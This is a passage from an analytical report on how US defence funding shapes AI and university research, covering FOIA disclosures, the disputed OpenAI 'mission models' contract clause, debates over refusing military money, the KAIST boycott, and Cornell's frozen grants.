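The totals don't show what the research was for, and even a full description of one project can leave this unclear. Computer scientists at Irvine built a system called TIPPERS, which uses signals collected around a building to work out where people are. It received $5.2 million from the Air Force's research laboratory and from Brandeis, a DARPA programme on data privacy, and it includes privacy protections, such as asking the people it tracks for permission to collect personal information. In 2019 it ran on a Navy destroyer during an exercise, and the university's computing school has praised its potential for monitoring soldiers. Someone compiling a database could accurately list TIPPERS under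 privacy, surveillance or naval operations.

The university's largest award in the article, nearly $27 million for a microelectronics hub, is larger than all 16 computer science grants combined. Payam Heydari, the professor who leads the university's part in the hub, pointed out that such chips go into commercial products as well as defence equipment. He also defended the military purpose, saying the United States had no choice but to advance its weapons. Readers can learn more about the purpose of the funding from his explanation than from any of the totals.

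These counts also have no category for AI safety research, so anyone looking for it would have to search individual awards for words such as "robustness" or "assurance". That search would still miss a project whose one-line description mentioned only autonomy.

### Asking for the documents

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. It is the only source in the table that can provide the terms of an agreement. The act covers agencies, not companies or private universities, though many public universities must answer similar requests under state law. An agency can withhold classified material, confidential business information and internal drafts, among other things. If it refuses or takes too long, the requester can sue.

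Agencies are supposed to respond to records requests within 20 working days, but they often take much longer. In *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064*, the journalist Joseph Cox asked for the contracts, invoices and statements of work for a single award to Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI. He had the award number, and he had already asked the Navy, which sent him to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. In March 2025 he was still waiting, two months after the official due date.

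A records request may reveal almost nothing. The Air Force Research Laboratory had paid more than $100,000 to a company that supplies generative AI to other parts of the DoD. Journalists who knew about the payment requested records to find out what it was for. The laboratory sent them page after page of solid black, as they reported in 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*.

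### The disputed OpenAI document

In 2025 the DoD signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build prototypes of military AI tools. The public announcements contained few details. The Intercept, an American news site, requested the contracts under FOIA and then sued for them with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group. The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, which the site described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

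Some of the work in these contracts is AI safety research or close to it. The companies agreed to forecast the risks of their coming models and join tabletop exercises that simulate real situations. Google was also to lead seminars on responsible AI. In return, the DoD could give the companies test datasets built around military uses and brief them on its missions. A database entry for a $200 million prototype would not show these details.

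The release also made specific criticism possible. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they forecast the risks of their own products. She wanted independent assessors to do this instead.

The most contested page is in amendment P00003 to OpenAI's contract. It lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines mission models as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A refusal is when a model declines a user's request. For example, the public version of ChatGPT would not help prioritise targets for drone strikes when The Intercept tested it for *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

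The released text does not define "minimal" or list the requests that the model should accept. Khlaaf thought the phrase likely meant few safeguards or none. It could also mean fewer mistaken refusals. Commercial models sometimes refuse harmless questions because they contain alarming words, which would reasonably annoy a military analyst who wants a summary of a report on nerve agents. A contract could require fewer mistaken refusals and keep the important ones, but a definition that specifies only minimal refusals does not distinguish between them.

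OpenAI says that the DoD proposed the clause in an earlier draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The DoD's spokesman gave a narrower denial, saying that the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company. This leaves open whether an earlier contract contained it.

Some evidence suggested that the document was final. The Intercept had asked the DoD only for executed contracts and told it to leave out drafts, and none of the pages it received is marked as a draft. OpenAI and the government had also signed a separate document on 6 February 2026. It indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day, but does not establish which wording OpenAI accepted.

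The Intercept therefore asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the DoD in the lawsuit, who confirmed that the page came from the signed version. Hours later, after the journalists had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation because the DoD needed more time to look into it.

Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the department's head of research and engineering, then suggested that the document might have been a draft, but could not explain why the DoD had released it. He promised a full account of the error, said he would check whether the DoD could share the right version, and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the "correct document" would follow, but gave no date.

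TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, published on 13 September, reported no new version, and by early October there was still no news that the DoD had released one. OpenAI has not published the full contract.

OpenAI itself attributes the wording to the DoD, which is strong evidence that the department wanted such a model. The evidence that OpenAI agreed is weak, because it rests mainly on a confirmation that the lawyer has withdrawn. OpenAI's account is plausible, and a flat denial would be risky if the signed version were likely to come out and contradict it. But the release might not settle the matter. OpenAI's later agreement of 27 February, which covers classified networks, has the same heading about mission models, and the DoD has blacked out all the text under it, as well as the whole of a section called "System Oversight". If it does the same to the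 final P00003, the public will still have to rely on the two parties' word.

The Intercept has its own dispute with OpenAI, which it sued in 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. It discloses this in its reports and printed the denials. The main facts about the released page do not depend on The Intercept's interpretation, because the DoD supplied the page and OpenAI acknowledges that it was a draft.

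### Who can act on a disclosure, and when

No one is required to read what the government discloses. An IRB must review a study before approving it, but no official has to check an award database for worrying projects, and a journalist who finds one cannot stop it. A judge in a FOIA case can order an agency to release a contract but does not decide whether the contract was a good idea.

At UC Irvine, the people most interested in the figures had little power over the research. Students had already protested in October 2025 against weapons manufacturers at a career fair. One activist told New University that when students had raised their concerns before, the university had focused on containing the protests. The deans of computing and engineering did not respond to the newspaper. The figures might still help a faculty senate or donor that wanted to ask why the university counts so many more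 agreements than projects.

Members of Congress have more influence because they can call hearings, change the law and restrict spending, though a single senator cannot force the DoD to answer a letter. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter to the DoD about its AI contracts. For the agreements on classified networks, the letter cites the department's own press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (War Department), which announces deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. A press release is a poor basis for oversight because the DoD chooses what goes into it.

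Disclosure through FOIA also tends to come late. The Intercept published the documents about 14 months into OpenAI's two-year prototype agreement, and seven months after OpenAI signed the expanded version. By then the DoD had made a further agreement that put OpenAI's models on its classified networks. Faster procurement makes this worse. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, notes that the DoD's Defense Innovation Unit has fast-tracked contracts for experimental drones. If the DoD can buy a system in months and a records request takes a year, the public may read the contract after soldiers have started using the system.

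Earlier in 2026, incomplete public information led to a change in a defence contract within days. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* summarised the company's classified-network agreement and included a promise that the DoD would not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance. Critics doubted that the contract secured this. Employees publicly questioned the deal, some customers cancelled their accounts, and leaks suggested that OpenAI had courted the Pentagon while its rival Anthropic was still negotiating. OpenAI then announced an extra clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*.

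This is fairly good evidence that publicity can change a military AI contract. Publicity worked quickly because OpenAI needs its employees and customers, and both could leave. A small contractor that sells only to the DoD has no subscribers who could do the same. The public also saw only the parts of the contract that OpenAI chose to share. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had not formally signed the new language when the change became known. OpenAI did not respond when The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language that month, so outsiders could not check how the new clause fitted with the rest of the agreement.

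### The case for confidentiality

The DoD has good reasons to keep some of this information secret. A contract may reveal which systems the DoD is testing and where they fail, and an enemy could use both. Companies do not want competitors to see their prices or technical plans, and some might refuse to work with the government if it published them. During the dispute between Anthropic and the DoD, thezvi (2026) argued in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the contracts and negotiations needed to be confidential, and that Anthropic was wise not to share terms without the DoD's permission. thezvi also acknowledged that the missing details were very important.

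Drafts have a particular claim to confidentiality because people negotiate more freely when they can propose wording, hear objections and withdraw it without defending it in public. If OpenAI's account is true, the release of P00003 publicly linked the company to a clause it had rejected. The DoD could have corrected this quickly by releasing the signed wording with only the sensitive parts blacked out.

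These arguments justify withholding some details, but they are weaker for the basic terms. An enemy gains little from learning that a university needs permission to publish, or that a contract gives the company some oversight of its model, though it might gain more from an exact list of the requests a military model refuses. The DoD could therefore publish who is paying, the general purpose and any limits on publication or use, and withhold test results, datasets and prices. Most AI Forge projects should not need even this much secrecy, since the work has to qualify as fundamental research.

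### Does disclosure change what researchers do?

There is little direct evidence on whether disclosing defence funding changes how AI researchers behave. Experiments on other conflicts of interest suggest that disclosure can have unintended effects. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the volunteers guessed high. These advisers exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about the incentive than when they didn't, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. One explanation is that the advisers felt freer to exaggerate because the volunteers had been warned.

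Disclosure can also make readers too suspicious. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funding source. The doctors trusted trials less when a drug company was the stated funder, even if the methods were rigorous. Readers who treated DARPA's name the same way might dismiss a sound test of a vision system, even though the DoD has an obvious interest in knowing whether its vehicles' vision systems work.

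Both experiments concern bias in advice or evidence, but the usual worry about defence funding is that even accurate research can help to build a weapon. Readers learn about the funding from an acknowledgement at the end of the paper, after the research is done. It would be more useful to tell people while they are deciding whether to do the work. A doctoral student, for instance, could ask to see the solicitation and the terms of the award before joining the project.

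## Does it matter when researchers or universities refuse defence money?

Refusal means that a researcher, university or company decides not to take defence money, or to stop taking it. A doctoral student who dislikes the terms of a DARPA award, for example, can stay off the project. People can refuse without showing that the research involves human subjects or that the contract contains a secrecy clause, so they can turn down work that no ethics board or contracts office would stop. The usual objection is that someone else will take the money and do the work anyway, perhaps less well. Whether that is true depends on how many other people could do the work, and on what the person who refused would have contributed besides labour.

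### The dispute over AICRAFT

In early 2026 AE Studio advertised AICRAFT, its DARPA-funded series of two-week pilots, on a forum for alignment researchers. Mordechai Rorvig, a science journalist who used to cover AI for Quanta Magazine, replied that the forum shouldn't welcome such advertisements. He considered armed forces about the worst possible users of AI in terms of misuse. He compared AE Studio to a petrochemical company that goes to an environmental conference to recruit help with cleaner oil extraction. The company could no doubt use the expertise, but the conference has a different purpose.

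Rorvig also suspected that militaries want alignment so that they can build AI that is as dangerous as possible. He wanted AI to have firm moral principles as well, such as a commitment to peace and lawful behaviour. He said he spoke only for himself and that most people on the forum might disagree.

Defenders of AICRAFT answered that it was basic research, in category 6.1. They argued that even someone who shared all of Rorvig's values would have no reason to oppose it unless they wanted to halt all basic alignment research. They also accused him of caring more about avoiding complicity than about results. In their view, the DoD will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, and the systems will be less well aligned if they don't. They added that the DoD has a stronger incentive than the leading AI companies to solve alignment, because it can't field unpredictable systems.

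Developers already train models to decline some requests, so it was hasty to dismiss moral principles for AI as a wish rather than a technical proposal. The customer is a large part of the obstacle to adopting such principles. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

### What each side has to assume

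Rorvig assumes that unreliability is holding the military back, so that fixing it would let the military do more harm. His opponents need to assume almost the opposite, that the DoD will field AI at much the same pace whether or not anyone makes it reliable. But they weaken this assumption when they claim that the DoD can't field unpredictable systems. If that is true, withholding the research would delay those systems, which is presumably what Rorvig wants.

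The January strategy supports the claim that the DoD will build AI even if researchers or universities refuse its money. The department told its commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it told officials to remove obstacles in areas including testing and certification. A later strategy covering warships and Marine Corps units makes the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

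The same statement counts against the idea that the DoD has a strong incentive to solve alignment. An organisation that ranks speed above alignment may not wait for the research, and may ignore the results if using them would take time. Anyone who joins AICRAFT to make military AI safer is therefore assuming that the DoD will adopt the pilots' results.

Both sides could be right about different systems. The DoD plans to give leading AI models to three million civilian and military staff, and imperfect alignment seems unlikely to stop it. But commanders have good reason not to want an aircraft that chooses its own targets if it might attack their own side, so more reliable software could persuade them to use one. A general method for making language models easier to correct might well help with both kinds of system.

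### Arguments for refusing and for accepting

In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) give a fuller answer than Rorvig's to the claim that AICRAFT is only basic research. They argue that even basic research for a military agency contributes to weapons development by bringing academics and the armed forces closer together, making the relationship seem normal, and helping knowledge and staff move between them. They describe AI researchers as "implicated subjects", a term for people who contribute to a harmful system or benefit from it without controlling it. They say the term is meant to prompt reflection rather than assign guilt.

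On this view the harm comes from the relationship with the funder, so a project can do harm even if it has no application yet. AE Studio's description of AICRAFT as the first direct engagement between DARPA and the alignment community partly supports this. But the argument would apply just as well to a DoD grant for research on how to stop weapons from hitting civilians, and many people who dislike military funding would want that research done.

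Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia recommend refusing military money when possible and turning instead to civilian government grants, professional societies, philanthropic foundations, companies with an ethical mission and crowdfunding. They acknowledge that refusal is harder for some people than others. A tenured professor may have real influence over which grants a laboratory seeks, while early-career researchers have much less freedom and international students run extra risks if they protest. The alternatives may also be scarce. They cite an estimate that the DoD accounted for 95 percent of the potential value of federal AI spending in 2023, although that covers far more than university research.

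One proposal for researchers who can't avoid military funding is that they examine how their work serves military agendas and look for ways to sabotage those agendas through collective direct action. This is a poor fit for safety research, because someone who sabotaged a project on the reliability of a vehicle's vision system could leave soldiers and civilians in more danger than if she had refused the money.

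In a 2016 blog post, *Why I took military funding*, Joanna Bryson defended accepting some. The US Air Force's research office had approached her in 2008 to improve computer simulations of social behaviour, as part of a call for research on cultural variation. She says a gut-level pacifism made her reluctant, but the early years of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq helped persuade her. She believed American planners had made mistakes in those years that led to many deaths, and that a better understanding of other cultures might have prevented those mistakes.

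Bryson also doubted that any useful research is safe from military use. She already published her code openly and did not know who was using it. Her proposal to the Air Force was based on her research into the evolution of language, a subject that one acquaintance angrily told her nobody could use for good or bad. The acquaintance gave this as her own reason for studying it.

Bryson refused other military money. When she was looking for work around 2001, as she finished her doctorate, she found that American funding in her area of AI was all for battlefield robotics. She didn't think that taking people out of warfare would make the world safer, and she moved to England largely for that reason. She judged funding by what the military wanted the work for. This allows finer distinctions than a rule against all military money, but it relies on the researcher's guess about what the military will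 do. Bryson thought that better social science could save lives, but she gave no evidence that the Air Force had used hers to do so.

### Forty applicants or twelve

Suppose a defence programme has 10 places for researchers. If 40 qualified people apply and 15 then refuse, 25 remain and the programme fills every place. If only 12 apply and 5 refuse, 7 remain and 3 places stay empty.

With *N* qualified applicants, *P* places and *R* refusals, the number of empty places is *P* − (*N* − *R*), or zero if that is negative. Places go unfilled only when *R* is greater than *N* − *P*. In the pool of 40 it takes 31 refusals to leave one place empty, and in the pool of 12 it takes three. One person refusing alone will usually change nothing in the larger pool, but a group that passes the threshold can leave places empty, so refusers have a reason to organise.

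A refusal does not always leave the work undone, even when few others are qualified to do it, because one willing substitute is enough. Only a handful of companies make frontier AI models, yet when Anthropic refused to give the DoD unrestricted use of its models, OpenAI quickly made its own deal (Hanna, Muldowney and Bender, 2026, *Let's Be Evil*).

AICRAFT's defenders warned Rorvig that staying away could leave the DoD with much worse alignment. That is true only if alignment researchers are scarce, as AE Studio believes they are, because otherwise others would easily fill the places. But scarcity would also make refusal effective. It makes each researcher's choice matter more, whether they join or stay away, and the right choice still depends on whether the work is good or harmful.

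Counting places also treats all researchers as equally able. Suppose the 15 of the 40 applicants who refuse are the best five and ten who rank below 15th. The programme will then take the people ranked 6th to 15th instead of the top ten. This hardly matters if the 15th applicant is nearly as good as the first, but it matters a lot if the best five had the only promising ideas. AICRAFT looks for ideas that would otherwise go untested, so a replacement would probably bring a different idea, and the original one might never get its pilot.

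Some researchers also lend a programme legitimacy. A well-known alignment researcher who joined AICRAFT would make it easier for AE Studio to recruit others and to argue for more government money, even if her pilot failed. Her replacement might do equally good work without that effect. Rorvig's objection was partly about such legitimacy, since he was asking what a forum for AI safety should welcome rather than how many people would apply.

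Refusal can cause delay even when the programme finds a replacement. If a one-year project loses its leader and takes three months to find another, it loses a quarter of its time. Whether the delay is good depends on the project. The person who refused may welcome a delay to a better targeting system, but probably should not welcome one to a test of whether the current system mistakes civilians for soldiers.

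People who refuse defence money also give up any influence they would have had from inside. A researcher who designs a test can insist that it include civilians, or notice that a contractor is drawing too strong a conclusion from the results. An AICRAFT participant, who contributes about four hours, can shape her own pilot but is unlikely to change how the DoD uses AI. Someone who spends years on a programme has a better chance, but may find it harder to leave if the DoD ignores her advice. AICRAFT's defenders did not say how much influence they expected participants to have.

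### How many AI professionals would refuse

In 2020, after employee protests had led Google not to renew its contract for Project Maven, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed people with AI skills at American companies about defence-funded work. It emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May, and 160 replied, a response rate of 4 percent. Both halves of the report's title, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), come from respondents' answers.

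Of the 140 people who answered the main question, 38 percent felt positive about working on a DoD-funded AI project, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative. The most common reason for reluctance was discomfort with how the DoD might use the work. The most common attraction was interesting problems, and just under half of those asked chose the ability to influence the DoD as a compelling benefit. A majority said they would be more willing if the funding was only for basic research, so the "basic research" label that AICRAFT's defenders relied on does seem to affect people's decisions.

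CSET also gave each respondent one of several hypothetical contracts and asked whether they would work on it. For a project to help the DoD predict extreme weather for disaster relief, 86 percent were willing when the work was for the United States and 81 percent when it was done with allies abroad. For augmented-reality headsets that would make American soldiers more effective in combat, 42 percent were willing. The groups were very small. Only 19 people considered the American headset project, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 23 to 64 percent.

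The low response rate is a bigger problem, because people with strong feelings about the DoD may have been more or less likely to answer. Aiken and colleagues tested this by removing references to defence and national security from some invitations, which barely changed the response rate. Respondents also resembled the wider group in location and employer size. These findings are mildly reassuring, but Aiken and colleagues called their results only a first step.

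The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It came before ChatGPT and the DoD's public dispute with Anthropic, and it covered company employees, not academics or alignment researchers. Its figures still show how much the number of applicants matters. If applicants had the same views as the respondents, and everyone who wasn't willing to work on the American headset project refused it, a pool of 40 would leave about 17 people for the 10 places, while a pool of 12 would leave five.

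### The boycott of KAIST

Researchers can also put pressure on a military project by refusing to work with the institution that hosts it. In February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. A Korean newspaper reported that the centre would develop AI for weapons, including a missile, submarines and armed quadcopters. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, and waited two weeks. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said that as far as he knew, Walsh got no reply.

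Walsh then organised the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). More than 50 researchers in 30 countries signed it, including Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They promised to boycott every part of KAIST until its president assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". During the boycott, they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or contribute to its research projects.

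The substitution argument is much weaker for the KAIST boycott. Although Hanwha could easily have found other engineers, KAIST would have struggled to find other researchers of Hinton's or Bengio's standing to work with, and the boycott would have affected departments that had nothing to do with weapons. The signatories also gave up little, since none of them depended on the centre for money.

Shin responded almost immediately, saying he was saddened by the threat and denying that KAIST intended to work on lethal autonomous weapons. He promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*. Walsh said at first that this left some questions unanswered, because he had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous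 weapons, one of them a submarine. But by 9 April the signatories had accepted the assurance and called off the boycott, Times Higher Education reported.

The signatories had no way to verify that KAIST would keep its promise. In their letter, they had not asked for inspections, published contracts or regular reports, and they had not defined meaningful human control. According to NDTV, KAIST said the centre would still work on command and control, navigation for large unmanned undersea vehicles, and the tracking and recognition of objects. A system that recognises objects could guide a weapon with or without a person in charge, and a reader of the published research might not be able to tell which.

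Russell told Hsu, in *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, that the assurance was the best the signatories could hope for unless KAIST repudiated the contract. Many of them thought they would have to monitor its work to see whether the president's declaration meant anything. The headline of Hsu's article is therefore overstated. The signatories obtained a public promise within days, but the contract remained, and KAIST maintained that it had never planned to build such weapons. The boycott is good evidence that prominent researchers can get a university to make a public commitment, but it does little to show that they changed what its engineers did.

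### The cost of leaving after signing

A university that refuses funding before signing an agreement loses the money. If it tries to leave after signing, it may also break its contract. The University of Galway in Ireland faced this problem in 2026 as leader of Asterisk, a €4 million European Union project to produce hydrogen directly from seawater. The project involved neither AI nor defence funding, but protesters wanted Galway to leave because one of the partners was Technion, an Israeli institute that develops military technology (The Irish Times, *University of Galway leaves EU research project due to links with Israel*, 2026).

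In February the university said that a single partner could not leave without breaching its contract, and that being the lead partner made its own position more complicated, according to The Journal. In June the Irish Centre for Human Rights added to the pressure with an open letter noting that the Israeli armed forces were investing in drones powered by hydrogen fuel cells. On 17 November Galway's president, David Burn, announced that the university was withdrawing. He acknowledged that a lead partner still had no legal way to end its role unilaterally.

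The University of Galway announced that it would leave an Israeli-linked research project but did not explain how. More than a week later it had given no timeline, and Pearce Clancy, an Irish legal academic, said it was unclear whether the university would face legal consequences, according to SIN's *University of Galway campaigners claim victory over Israeli-linked research project* (2026). SIN also reported that a pro-Israel group had spent two years fighting the University of Granada in court over the university's decision to cut ties with Israeli institutions.

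Ghent University fared somewhat better. After deciding in 2024 to end its Israeli partnerships, it waited for the European Commission's view before leaving OSTEONET, a project on models of bone tissue. The Commission did not object or impose sanctions, but it did not say whether the withdrawal was regular or irregular, according to The Brussels Times' *UGent pulls out of European project over Israeli collaboration*. In May 2026 Ghent announced that it would leave five more projects using the same approach, which had let it avoid major compensation claims. Its rector told reporters that the university had lost research partners, funding and doctoral places, according to Erkul Dayanc (2026) in *Belgian university to withdraw from 5 EU education projects involving Israeli partners*. Critics complained that the withdrawals had taken too long.

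A US university can usually end a federal defence grant by giving written notice, though it may then have to find other money for the students who depend on it. Withdrawing from a contract could be a breach, because the university has promised to deliver something. Hokkaido University gave up its defence grant for research on ships partway through, but leaving is harder for a university that leads a project with many partners, because its withdrawal could stop their work too.

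Galway also promised to approve no new research agreements with Israeli partners, and Burn said the university had already turned some down. It could refuse new agreements without asking the Commission or its partners because it had not yet signed them.

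## What does a funder achieve by withdrawing?

Funders can also withdraw, by ending or suspending their support, and they often lose less by it than the university does. A charity might stop funding an AI safety group because the group has taken defence money. The charity would then be objecting to military work, much like a researcher who refuses a DARPA award. The DoD also stops payments or threatens to, but in the main recent cases it did not claim that the research itself was unethical.

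### A $2 million grant against a $4 million contract

Suppose an AI safety group receives $2 million a year from a foundation, and the DoD offers it a contract worth $4 million a year. The foundation says it will end its grant if the group signs. The group expects to raise half of the lost money from other donors, so signing would cost it $1 million a year and bring in $4 million. If it considers only the money, it will sign.

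More generally, suppose the foundation gives *G* and the group could replace a share *r* of it. Losing the foundation's money would then cost the group (1 − *r*)*G*. If the contract is worth *D* and the group could replace a share *s* of it with other work, turning it down would cost (1 − *s*)*D*. The group has a financial reason to give in to the threat only if (1 − *r*)*G* is greater than (1 − *s*)*D*. In this example, the group would need to be able to replace more than three-quarters of the contract.

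This treats a dollar from the foundation and a dollar from the DoD as equally useful, which they may not be. If the group had to spend $3.7 million of the contract on engineers and computing for the DoD's project, it would have only $300,000 left for other work, whereas it might be free to spend the whole foundation grant on research it chose. A group that cared mainly about its own research could then reasonably turn the contract down, while one that thought the DoD's project was valuable would still want it.

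Foundations have more leverage if they act together, partly because they would otherwise replace one another. If two foundations each gave the group $2 million and both threatened to leave, the group would risk losing as much as the contract was worth, unless another donor stepped in. A dominant donor is also hard to replace. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) has paid for much of the AI safety research done outside companies, so many groups would struggle to replace its funding.

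If the threat fails and the foundation leaves, the group becomes more dependent on the military. With both funders, it would have had $6 million a year, two-thirds of it from the DoD. Once other donors have replaced half of the foundation's $2 million grant, the group has $5 million, 80 percent of it from the DoD. The foundation also stops receiving the group's reports and loses any informal say in its plans. Leaving may still be right, because the foundation can give the money to someone else and stop supporting an organisation whose work it considers wrong.

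There appears to be no publicly documented case of a charitable funder leaving an AI safety group over defence work. It may have happened, since a foundation can let a grant run out without explaining why. Without a documented case, the argument for this kind of withdrawal rests on reasoning like the example above and on what funders have done in other fields.

### Conditions before the money arrives

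A foundation can avoid some of these problems by setting its conditions in advance. It could bar a group from spending the grant on weapons research, or require notice before the group accepts any defence contract. The group would then know what funding it might lose before it signs a contract, and could still turn the contract down without breaking an agreement.

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, has such a condition. Its founding regulation requires funded research to focus exclusively on civil applications. The rule concerns a project's aim, so a team could not use the money to improve a targeting system, but it could develop a vision system for ambulances even if an army might later use the same method.

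Horizon Europe's civilian-only rule applies to projects rather than organisations, so a university can run a Horizon Europe project in one laboratory and a defence project in the next. The rule keeps a civilian budget from paying for weapons research, but it puts no pressure on the university to give up its defence contracts. A foundation that wanted to apply such pressure would need a condition covering all of the recipient's work, which many universities would probably refuse to accept for one grant.

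The EU has been moving away from the strict version of the rule. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception that would let part of the European Innovation Council, which supports start-ups with Horizon Europe money, back technology with military uses. In July it proposed opening Horizon Europe's successor, which starts in 2028, to research with both civil and military uses. If that proposal is adopted, a university that relied on the EU's rule to keep its European projects civilian would need its own rule.

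Conditions also need someone to enforce them. In 1978 the Ford Foundation offered Cornell University $500,000 to endow its Peace Studies Program, which did research on arms control. Cornell agreed to add $250,000 and to pay the programme an annual supplement, starting at $30,000 and rising over time. Cornell never paid the supplement. In 1983 a Cornell vice-president drafted a memo warning that the university had not met its commitments to Ford, but later attempts to make administrators acknowledge the commitments failed. Ford's interests had changed by the early 1990s, and it does not appear to have pursued the matter.

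Recipients can also meet a condition without doing what the funder hoped. In 2002 the MacArthur Foundation offered universities money for scientists to work on security policy, provided that the universities kept paying for the posts afterwards. Cornell created a new post, but many others used the money for posts they already had. A foundation that funded an AI safety group's civilian research could have the same problem, because the group might spend the grant on work it would have done anyway and move its own money to a defence project.

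### When foundations left security studies

The Ford and MacArthur foundations helped build security studies, the academic field that examines war and how to prevent it, and later reduced their support. In 1973 Ford began paying for university centres on arms control at Harvard, Cornell and elsewhere. From 1984 MacArthur gave even more, awarding $133 million to 655 recipients in about seven years.

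The Ford and MacArthur foundations changed their priorities when the Cold War ended. Ford turned to social problems within the United States, while MacArthur began funding other subjects, such as migration, and eventually ended its institutional support for Cornell's programme. Neither foundation was protesting against military funding, but their withdrawal left the field with less money, particularly for research on nonviolence and the ethics of war.

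Other funders with different priorities arrived after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2008 the DoD created the Minerva Research Initiative, which typically gave social scientists $15 million to $20 million a year to study subjects it considered strategically important. Critics feared that this would draw academics towards the DoD's questions. Foundations set up by the businessmen Charles and David Koch, who favoured a less interventionist foreign policy, later paid for security centres at several universities.

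The DoD created Minerva in response to terrorism and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, not because the earlier foundations had left. But their departure left scholars who disliked the DoD's terms with fewer alternatives. The DoD was no more dependable as a funder, since it terminated Minerva in 2025.

A charity that dislikes defence funding has a reason not to leave AI safety research altogether, because DARPA and the AI companies already pay for such research and could fill the gap much sooner than the DoD did in security studies. The charity would do better to move its grant from a group that takes defence money to one that does not. Researchers who wanted to avoid the DoD would then still have somewhere to work, even if the first group signed a DoD contract.

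### Cornell's stop-work orders

A foundation often waits for a grant to run out, but the DoD can stop a project partway through. In early April 2025 it sent Cornell more than 75 stop-work orders. Such an order requires a contractor to immediately halt all or part of the work for 90 days, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Administrators Lack Information to Confirm $1 Billion Federal Funding Cut* (2025).

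The official explanation concerned the university's treatment of its students, not its research. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Kotlikoff Joins More Than 230 Higher Education Leaders in Signing Letter* (2025), a Trump administration official connected the wider funding freeze to investigations under Title VI, the civil rights law that bars discrimination by institutions receiving federal money. The Department of Education was examining allegations of antisemitism connected with pro-Palestinian protests, as well as diversity programmes that the administration considered discriminatory.

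Cornell had trouble finding out what the government had frozen. More than a week after the press reported a freeze of more than $1 billion, the university's president, Michael Kotlikoff, said Cornell still had no formal notification (The Cornell Daily Sun, *The University Still Has Not Gotten Formal Notification of the Funding Freeze*, 2025). Administrators later put the total in stop-work orders and terminated grants at about $250 million (The Cornell Daily Sun, *Cornell Reaches Settlement With Trump Administration to Restore Federal Funding*, 2025).

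Some of the research was meant to make military equipment safer. Scientific American's *Trump's Cornell Funding Freeze Could Make U.S. Troops Less Safe* described the effect on Cornell's synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. The Air Force Research Laboratory was paying for two X-ray stations there to study materials used in aircraft and armour. Investigators also use the X-rays to find out why military parts have failed unexpectedly. The same Air Force money covered much of the synchrotron's running costs, so people familiar with the facility expected it to be unable to start new civilian projects either.

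The university's list of affected subjects included robotics and large-scale information networks but did not mention AI safety, though the same procedure could easily apply to AI safety research. A team testing whether a drone's software mistakes civilians for soldiers would have to stop as quickly as a team trying to make the drone more lethal, because the order to stop would depend on the university's dispute with the government, not on the project.

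Cornell regained its grants through a settlement rather than a court ruling. *Cornell University to pay $60M in deal with Trump administration* (Binkley, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the university agreed to pay $60 million and accept the administration's interpretation of civil rights law. The government reinstated the grants, including the DoD's, and closed the pending investigations into discrimination against students, but investigations into employment discrimination continued. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) adds that Cornell's president must certify compliance with the agreement every quarter, under penalty of perjury.

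Cornell had more than $250 million of research funding at stake, and no foundation was likely to replace most of it, which helps to explain why the university settled. Kotlikoff said that the deal upheld academic freedom, but some of the research may have been stopped for as long as seven months. The administration froze the funding to enforce its civil rights policy, and neither the orders nor the settlement involved any judgement about whether the DoD's projects were harmful. The Air Force lost some of its own research because of the freeze.

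### Military education at Harvard and Brown

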